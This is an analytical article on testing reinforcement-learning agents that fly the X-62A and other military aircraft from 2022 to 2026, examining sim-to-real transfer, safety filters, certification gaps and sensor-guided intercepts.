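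Software updates were fast for aviation. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. Valpiani told Defense One that they could also load changes while the jet waited to take off, and that the crew could switch between versions of an agent in the air. Switching requires no new training and lets testers compare two policies on the same day in similar conditions. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin later worked similarly in Have Remy, a missile-evasion project, testing updates in hours before sending them to the aircraft.

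### September 2023: a crewed opponent

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The engagements took place over a couple of weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Two pilots sat in the X-62A as a precaution.

The team started with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the two aircraft fly almost straight at each other. Some fights began with one aircraft at a disadvantage. Valpiani told Air & Space Forces Magazine that students at the Test Pilot School had a major part in designing the tests.

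The agents now faced an opponent who had not come from a training league and could change tactics at will, but they still did not have to find that opponent. Hefron explains in The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* that pods on both aircraft created a data link, through which the F-16 sent its state to the X-62A. Valpiani called this "perfect state data", while Hefron said it contained noise and was less clean than simulation data. The link made the test more realistic than the 2020 contest, but a real enemy would not transmit its position.

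Accounts of the speed differ. Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other "at 1,200 miles per hour". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they flew at Mach 2. In The War Zone, Valpiani spoke of 1,200 mph "of closure", which suggests that the figure is the speed at which the jets approached each other. Two jets flying head-on at about 600 mph each would close at that rate. At 20,000 feet, 1,200 mph is about Mach 1.7, so "Mach 2" is probably a rounded closure speed that the magazine mistook for the speed of each aircraft.

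When two jets approach head-on at a combined speed of 1,200 mph, the gap between them shrinks by 1,760 feet per second, or 176 feet in a tenth of a second. From 2,000 feet apart, they would meet in a little over a second.

Delay also affects aim. If the opponent crosses 2,000 feet in front of the X-62A at 600 mph and the agent's data are a tenth of a second old, the opponent is 88 feet from its position in the data, an error of about 2.5 degrees. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a shot had to be within 1 degree. An agent that also receives the opponent's velocity can correct for most of this error if it trained with a similar delay, but an agent that trained without a delay will aim behind the target. Hefron gave no figure for the delay in the link.

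### Secretary Kendall's flight

On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A for about an hour while agents flew it against another crewed F-16. Copp, who covered the flight from Edwards for the Associated Press, writes that the jet exceeded 550 mph and pulled 5 g, and that the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other. Neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* (Hatch and Kozaitis, 2024), although Kendall pressed a button on his stick to start each automated engagement.

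Kendall saw three versions of the agents in 10 or 12 set-ups. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall*, he described the result as "roughly an even fight" against a pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. He thought the agents would have beaten a less experienced pilot, but said the technology was "not quite ready yet".

This is the most specific public statement about how well the agents fought, but it is Kendall's impression as a passenger on one flight. He also had a stake in the result, since by his own account ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with the Air Force's autonomous combat drone program.

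He had sounded more confident in December 2023. After a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed fighters, he said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", and that it reacts in a microsecond, while the best pilots take a few tenths of a second. He did not say whether those wins came in flight or in simulation. The microsecond figure is also doubtful for agents like these. Heron's contest agent issued about 10 commands a second, so it could take up to a tenth of a second to respond to something new, and the aircraft then needed time to move.

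### Checking the published claims

The official results for 2022 and 2023 are mostly counts. The Defense Department reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and Shield AI told The Aviationist that they took place in three test windows (*AI Agents in Action*, 2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights. *Does a Fighter Pilot Have to Be Human?* (Strauss, 2024) dates them from September 2023 to April 2024, with the dogfight at the end. Those dates are almost certainly wrong, since DARPA announced the September 2023 dogfights on April 17, 2024. The Defense Department's period includes September 2023, so its 21 flights probably include at least some of the dogfights.

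The 12 flights of December 2022 served both ACE and AACO, and AACO had flown 10 sorties on the aircraft by the summer of 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force (2023). Some flights may have carried agents from both programs, so subtracting 12 from 21 does not give the number of ACE flights in 2023.

Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of "flight-critical" software over the 21 flights. That averages nearly 5,000 lines a flight and shows how easily engineers could modify the system. It does not measure how much the agents learned, because a policy stores what it has learned in its network's weights, and the changed lines could belong to interfaces, safety checks or hand-written rules. "Flight-critical" is also a loose description, because the case for flying the agents at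 all rested on the aircraft staying safe if they failed.

Shield AI told The Aviationist in an interview that engineers refined up to 8 million parameters per agent during one four-week window. This number mainly reflects the size of the network, because a training update normally changes most parameters at least slightly. Small changes to every parameter can leave the agent's flying almost the same.

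Kohler also reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This covers takeovers by a pilot, but not how often the automatic safety trips disengaged an agent. That number would be a useful measure of transfer, since an agent that reached the X-62A's limits rarely in simulation but often in flight would have revealed a gap between the two.

TWZ quotes a speaker in a DARPA video as saying that the agents never violated the training rules during the campaign. This is a stronger claim, because the rules set definite limits. Its weight depends on the number of engagements, which the speaker did not give. If each of the 21 flights had included 10 engagements, zero violations in 210 engagements would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 1.4%. Engineers also reprogrammed the agents almost daily, so no single version produced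 that record. Shield AI's closure problem also suggests that an agent can follow the rules and still fly in a way that pilots find unacceptable.

The dogfight results are classified, so outsiders cannot compare an agent's win rate in flight with its win rate in simulation. Hefron argued that asking who won misses the purpose of the tests, which he fairly described as showing that agents could fly safely in air combat.

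Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, told TWZ in April 2024 that its fighter agent wins 99.9% of its engagements. The figure most likely comes from simulation, which makes it a measure of $J_{\text{sim}}$ and no evidence of transfer. Live dogfights could not have produced it, because a 99.9% win rate with even one loss takes 1,000 engagements. By Copp's count, the X-62A had made only about two dozen dogfighting flights by May 2024, which would come to about 300 engagements at a dozen per flight.

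AACO's main claim concerned a different aircraft, the XQ-58A drone, which its agents flew for three hours on July 25, 2023, after training in simulation, flying on the X-62A and passing hardware-in-the-loop tests. In the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, Col. Tucker Hamilton says the flight made it possible to develop agents with skills "immediately transferrable to other autonomy programs". This is a forecast about future agents. The AACO team had trained an agent to fly the XQ-58A, so the flight shows that its methods worked on a second aircraft, but not that a policy trained for the X-62A could fly the drone unchanged.

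### The missing route to certification

In April 2024, when the dogfights became public, Valpiani said that no route existed for certifying such agents. Engineers approve ordinary flight software by writing down what the program must do, tracing each requirement to the code that carries it out, and testing the result under normal and abnormal conditions. A neural network is hard to approve this way because its behavior comes from millions of weights, and no particular group of them corresponds to a rule such as "stay above 10,000 feet". Testers can try many situations, but they cannot try all of them.

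About five weeks before the first flights, the Air Force warned in an advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), that learning software typically fails to meet some of the service's criteria for safety-critical software, and that programs might need special architectures and tailored standards. A program could therefore negotiate approval for its own system, but it had no standard procedure to follow. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) likewise found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI.

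There still appears to be no general route to certifying AI for flight in 2026. U.S. and European civil aviation regulators are developing guidance on adapting existing standards to AI, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Agents began flying ordinary F-16s that the Air Force had modified under its VENOM program, but DARPA (2026) describes these as test flights in which a pilot can take back control with a switch. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

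One line of research tries to avoid certifying the agent by placing a simpler system between it and the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues designed the safety filter that flew on the X-62A in 2024 for this purpose. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a prepared escape maneuver, such as a return to level flight, and checks that the maneuver would keep it within its limits. It then blends the agent's command $u_{\text{agent}}$ with the escape command $u_{\text{backup}}$:

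$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{agent}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is 0 and the agent has full control. As the margin shrinks, $\lambda$ rises toward 1 and the escape maneuver gradually takes over, whereas a safety trip disengages the agent immediately. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot took the agent's place and sometimes deliberately tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues report that the filter enforced them every time, apart from small errors such as the brief overshoot in load factor. The mathematical guarantee holds only to the extent that the aircraft model is accurate, so the sim-to-real gap still affects the filter. However, engineers have to verify only one model and one escape maneuver, rather than everything a neural network might do.

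## Missile evasion and sensor-guided intercepts, 2025 and 2026

ACE's dogfights were meant to show that agents could fly safely near another aircraft, and evidence about transfer from simulation to real flight was a by-product. In 2025 the Test Pilot School and Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, ran a project called Have Remy mainly to study transfer. It was named after the rat in *Ratatouille* who steers a human cook. Agents trained in simple, randomized simulations had to fly the real X-62A away from a simulated missile.

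### How Have Remy worked

Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, told Aerospace America that Lockheed Martin began with "dozens of different agents". The agents trained in Supermassive, a simulation engine that ran billions of missions in hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* attributes this speed to a move from ordinary processors to graphics processors. A billion missions in 12 hours is about 23,000 a second, which requires a very simple simulation.

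The best agents then moved up to medium- and high-fidelity simulators. At the highest level, test pilot students sat in the simulator's cockpit and watched the maneuvers they expected to see in flight. An agent that scores well only because of an error in the simple simulator will probably lose its advantage in a detailed one with different errors, but these tests can't reveal an error that all the simulators share.

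At least five agents flew the aircraft, in about six flights in the fall of 2025. The crew took off by hand, picked a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until it dodged the simulated missile, was hit, or exceeded a safety limit, and then the crew took over. The missile warning was also simulated, so the flights did not test a real sensor, although Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* describes the threat as a surface-to-air missile that the onboard AI detected.

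Lockheed Martin reports more than 100 test points, or about 17 per flight. If the crews divided 100 test points evenly among five agents, each agent flew 20. Even if an agent succeeded in all 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Domain randomization

Where league training varies the opponent, domain randomization varies the simulator's physics. Developers choose a set of simulator parameters $\xi$, such as mass, drag and control delay, and a probability distribution $p$ over their values. Each training run draws new values, and training looks for the policy that maximizes the average result:

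$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi, f_\xi)\right]$$

Here $f_\xi$ is the simulator with those values. An early and influential example, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), varied 95 parameters for a robot that moved a puck on a table. One of these parameters was the time between actions, a simple model of delay. *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the hope that the real world will look to the policy like one more sample from $p$.

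A small invented example shows what this buys and what it costs. An agent starts with its nose 10 degrees off target and makes ten decisions a second. Its policy has a single adjustable number, the gain $g$. At each step it commands a turn of $g$ times the error $e_t$, and the command takes effect $d$ steps later:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - g\,e_{t-d}$$

If the simulator has no delay, the best gain is 1, which removes the whole error in one step. If it draws delays of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds equally often, the gain with the lowest average error over the first second is about 0.4. The table gives that average error, in degrees, for both policies.

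| Control delay (s) | Trained with no delay ($g = 1$) | Trained on delays of 0 to 0.2 s ($g = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 16.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.4 | 18.0 | 7.8 |

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the policy with a gain of 1 keeps swinging 10 degrees to either side, and at 0.2 seconds its swings grow. The randomized policy is slower on an aircraft without delay but settles on target anywhere in its training range. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied the same idea to drone racing, training its policies with random delays of up to 40 milliseconds and small changes in mass, thrust and drag.

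All of this assumes that real conditions fall within the trained range. Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer on Have Remy, hoped that real dynamics would be "some intersection of all the domain randomizations you've done in training". The bottom row of the table shows a case outside that range. At 0.4 seconds, the randomized policy also loses control, overshooting by 13 degrees and then swinging back 16.

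A wider range would fix that case, but it would not help with an effect that the simulator lacks. If developers vary the strength of the aircraft's response to commands by 30% either way but never model delay, training still settles on a gain close to 1, and the policy still swings out of control when the real delay is 0.2 seconds.

Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) describe a similar problem in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*. They trained a small propeller-driven interceptor to chase other drones, varying the aircraft's parameters by up to 30%. In early flights, though, the onboard software updated the policy's inputs only 10 to 20 times a second, against 40 to 50 in training. Varying mass or drag could not have prepared the policy for this difference, and they name matching the two rates as one of their key insights.

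Lockheed Martin has not published which simulation parameters it varied for Have Remy, or by how much. The X-62A's ability to follow a model makes it more likely that the aircraft's real behavior fell within the range covered in simulation, but outsiders can't check this.

### An unexpected turn

Most of the maneuvers looked familiar. Wu described agents that rolled the jet 180 degrees and pulled, or weaved from side to side. Autonomy Global reported that the agents pulled just under 6 g, right at the limit, and stayed above a minimum speed without pilot intervention. Flying that close to a limit leaves little room for the kind of overshoot that Singletary and colleagues measured in 2024, so consistently staying within it would be good evidence that the agents' training transferred from simulation to real flight. No one has published the load-factor data or the number of trials that ended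 because an agent exceeded a safety limit.

A pilot normally turns left by banking left and pulling. Wang recalled that an agent surprised the crew by instead banking right and pushing, which also moves the aircraft left but produces negative g. The crew floated out of their seats during a wide outside turn that ended in a dive.

This was a transfer failure only if the same agent behaves differently in the simulator from the same starting point. If it also banks right and pushes there, the behavior transferred, and any fault lies in the training. A reward based only on survival does not favor positive g. If the simulated agent banks left and pulls, something about the real aircraft changed its behavior. Wu compared the odd maneuvers with traditional missile evasion but did not say how they compared with the simulation.

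Van Hamersveld and colleagues reported how their policy behaved in both simulation and flight. It swung the rudder rapidly back and forth in both, and onboard video showed the drone yawing from side to side in flight. The behavior transferred successfully, although the flying was poor. Their reward penalized abrupt control movements, but evidently not enough to prevent the oscillation.

A mismatch between simulation and flight in a single maneuver can also make the transfer look worse than it is. If two escapes are almost equally good, a tiny difference in the observed speed may make the policy choose one over the other, with no loss of performance. Developers therefore need to compare survival rates and limit violations over many trials as well as individual flight paths.

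### Replaying flights in simulation

Lockheed Martin says its engineers could recreate the agents' real-world behavior in simulation, which made quick updates possible. The company calls this "real-to-sim transfer". It has not described its method, but there are two standard ones, which serve different purposes.

Engineers can replay the commands recorded in flight in the simulator, starting from the recorded state. The agent plays no part in this test, so if the simulated aircraft drifts from the recorded path, the fault is in the aircraft model or the starting data. Engineers can also run the agent itself in the simulator, with the same starting conditions and missile, to see whether it issues the same commands. In this second test, a small error in the aircraft model can grow, because each wrong state leads to a different command.

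A simulator is more fairly tested on flights that were not used to tune it, because engineers can often adjust several parameters until even an inaccurate simulator reproduces a single flight. Van Hamersveld and colleagues fitted an aerodynamic model to one flight and checked it against another, where it followed the trend of the measurements but with sizeable errors. On the flight they fitted, the model's $R^2$ (1 would be a perfect fit) was 0.80 for lift and only 0.11 for side force. They judged this good enough and relied on domain randomization to cover the remaining error.

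The students also gave feedback on new monitoring algorithms, which Lockheed Martin says characterize how well an agent reproduces its simulated performance in flight. A simple monitor of this kind might average the distance between the recorded state $x_t$ and the simulated state $\hat x_t$:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - \hat x_t \rVert$$

with each quantity scaled so that feet and degrees are comparable. If $D$ came out larger than the spread among the randomized simulations, the aircraft would probably be outside the conditions that the agent had trained for. Lockheed Martin has published neither its algorithms nor any values they produced.

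The Aviationist could not tell from Lockheed Martin's announcement whether the project alternated between flying and retraining or went through each stage once. Autonomy Global's later account indicates a cycle in which the team updated the software almost overnight after each batch of flights and flew again the next day.

Wang, Wu and Matthew Beard, a Lockheed Martin manager on the project, judged that the method had succeeded in transferring the agents from simulation to real flight. They said the agents were not meant to dodge every missile, because some scenarios made evasion impossible. Their judgment deserves some weight because students had watched the agents in the simulator before flying with them. But all three worked on the project, and no technical paper reporting the project's measurements appears to be public.

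In tests of several learned controllers on a drone, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) reports that a time-weighted measure of tracking error was 35–60% higher in real flight than in simulation, while the steady error was zero in both. The controllers still reached the right position in real flight but performed worse on the way there. Lockheed Martin claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" for Have Remy but gives no comparable figure.

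### An easier interface: the L-29 flights

Lockheed Martin had made a similar claim in June 2024 about a less demanding task. *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024) describes an agent flying a University of Iowa L-29 jet trainer. The agent fought a virtual adversary in eight test cases per flight, including head-on fights and attempts to defeat a missile, and the team reported "clean sim-to-real transfer of learned behaviors".

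This agent commanded only heading, speed and altitude, and a lower control layer determined how to bank and pull to reach them. Such a layer corrects for many of the differences between the real aircraft and its model before they affect the agent. If the agent commands a 30-degree turn and the real jet turns at 2.7 degrees per second instead of the simulated 3, the jet reaches the new heading about a second late. An agent that controls the stick directly has to correct such errors itself, many times a second.

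The accounts of Have Remy do not list the agents' commands, but the negative-g turn implies that the agents had more detailed control than heading, speed and altitude. An agent limited to those three could command a left turn but could not choose to make it by banking right and pushing. The more detailed control makes the agents' transfer to real flight the more impressive result, if the measurements support it.

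Tom Schnell, the professor who led the Iowa side, said the L-29 system performed "even better in live flight than in simulation". The simulator had still predicted the wrong performance, and a gap between simulation and flight that helps in one scenario may hurt in another.

### The missing sensors

In May 2025, before Have Remy flew, *Search* pointed out that the X-62A's tests left out real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and any mission beyond air-to-air combat. *Search* also lists what can go wrong when agents have to rely on instruments. Radar warning receivers report threats that aren't there, radars can confuse one range or speed with another, and infrared cameras lose targets that stand out poorly against the sky. Without GPS, an aircraft's estimate of its position can drift by 0.8 nautical miles or more an hour.

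His own small experiments give some idea of the difficulty. He simulated an F-16 flying past missile sites, and a conventional autopilot reliably reached its goal when it had the sites' correct positions. When those positions were out of date and the sensor missed the change, the aircraft sometimes flew into missile range, even though the autopilot controlled it as well as before.

Have Remy used a simulated missile, so it did not address this criticism, but Have Heat partly did. In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A intercepted a real T-38 jet trainer using live data from Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, an Air Force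 spokesman said that human operators had locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfights, but the AI did so itself this time.

An infrared sensor detects heat and sends out no signal. According to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*, it therefore does not alert the target, and radio jamming does not affect it. A single passive sensor measures direction well, but it cannot directly measure distance.

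The small interceptor of van Hamersveld and colleagues shows how much this can matter. It estimated distance from the apparent width of its target. For a camera with focal length $f$ in pixels and a target of true width $W$ that appears $w$ pixels wide, the distance is

$$Z = \frac{fW}{w}$$

With their camera, a 1.7-meter wingspan covers about 9.5 pixels at 200 meters. If the detection software misjudges that width by up to two pixels, the estimated distance can range from about 165 to 253 meters. At 50 meters, the same error gives an estimate between 48 and 53 meters. The Legion Pod is far more capable, and the agent probably received its targeting information after the pod had processed it, but errors that change with distance are common to passive sensors.

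Sensor error also depends on how the agent flies, which was not true of the ACE data link. A hard turn can take the target out of view. The position estimate then gets worse, the next turn is based on that estimate, and the target becomes harder to find again. Developers therefore have to simulate the sensor's errors as well as the aircraft. Van Hamersveld and colleagues simulated random noise, errors that persisted for about a second, delays and runs of missed detections. The policy still had trouble when its estimates went beyond anything in training, which probably explains why the interceptor turned away in two of eight flights against a moving virtual target.

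For the virtual target, the researchers calculated where an imaginary drone would appear in the camera image and gave the policy that position, which let them test the flying without the detection software. When they switched to a real drone, the interceptor once pursued a bird or another aircraft that the detection software had mistaken for the target, but it flew normally throughout. Without the earlier tests, it would have been hard to tell whether the sensing or the control had failed. The X-62A's opponents followed much the same order over a longer period, from simulated aircraft in 2022 to a jet that transmitted its position in 2023 and one tracked by a sensor in 2026.

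Lockheed Martin gives the number of intercepts but not the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated, and it does not compare the flights with simulation. It also does not say how the T-38 flew or from which directions the X-62A approached. Direction can make a large difference. In simulation, van Hamersveld and colleagues' policy caught 83% of targets from behind but only 58% head-on. None of the published accounts mentions evasive flying, jamming or decoys. *Search* had found that a real sensor and an uncooperative adversary were both missing. Have Heat supplied the sensor but, as far as is known, did not include an uncooperative adversary.

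A radar should help with distance, which it measures directly. The Air Force expects to finish installing RTX's PhantomStrike radar on the X-62A by the end of 2026 and to begin more elaborate tests in early 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Have Holidays, VENOM and agents on other aircraft

A second project, Have Holidays, ran alongside Have Heat. Kohler reports that the team installed new chips for processing sensor data and an agent from a third party outside the large "prime" defense contractors. The team also tested stricter safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. The Air Force has not identified the agent's maker or said how well the agent flew. The project mainly tested how easily the X-62A can accept outside software, so it is useful preparation for later work on transferring agents from simulation to real flight but does not show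 how well they transfer.

The AI-controlled F-16 flights that DARPA announced in July 2026 matter more here because they used one of the six F-16s that the Air Force is modifying under VENOM, not the X-62A. Engineers automated the aircraft's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. The jet has no model-following system, so an agent has to control the F-16 with its own handling characteristics.

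DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program, which focuses on combat beyond visual range between several aircraft, will use the VENOM aircraft. AIR is also meant to produce better simulations. Lockheed Martin has an 18-month, $4.6 million contract to develop models of aircraft, sensors, electronic warfare and weapons for the program, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Taps Lockheed Martin for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement Program Support*. Models of sensors and jamming would address the part of the gap between simulation and real flight that Have Heat had only begun to explore.

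DARPA does not name the agent that flew the VENOM F-16 or say whether it had ever flown the X-62A. OJ Sanchez, then general manager of Skunk Works, promised in February 2026 to use Have Remy's AI and data in uncrewed aircraft, and Wang and Wu expect Have Remy's training and evaluation methods to carry over to AIR. These are plans to reuse methods and data, and no published account of ACE, AACO, Have Remy, Have Heat, Have Holidays or VENOM reports a policy trained for the X-62A flying another aircraft unchanged. Such a transfer is plausible, since van Hamersveld and colleagues cite earlier work in which domain randomization produced a single network that could fly physically different quadcopters.
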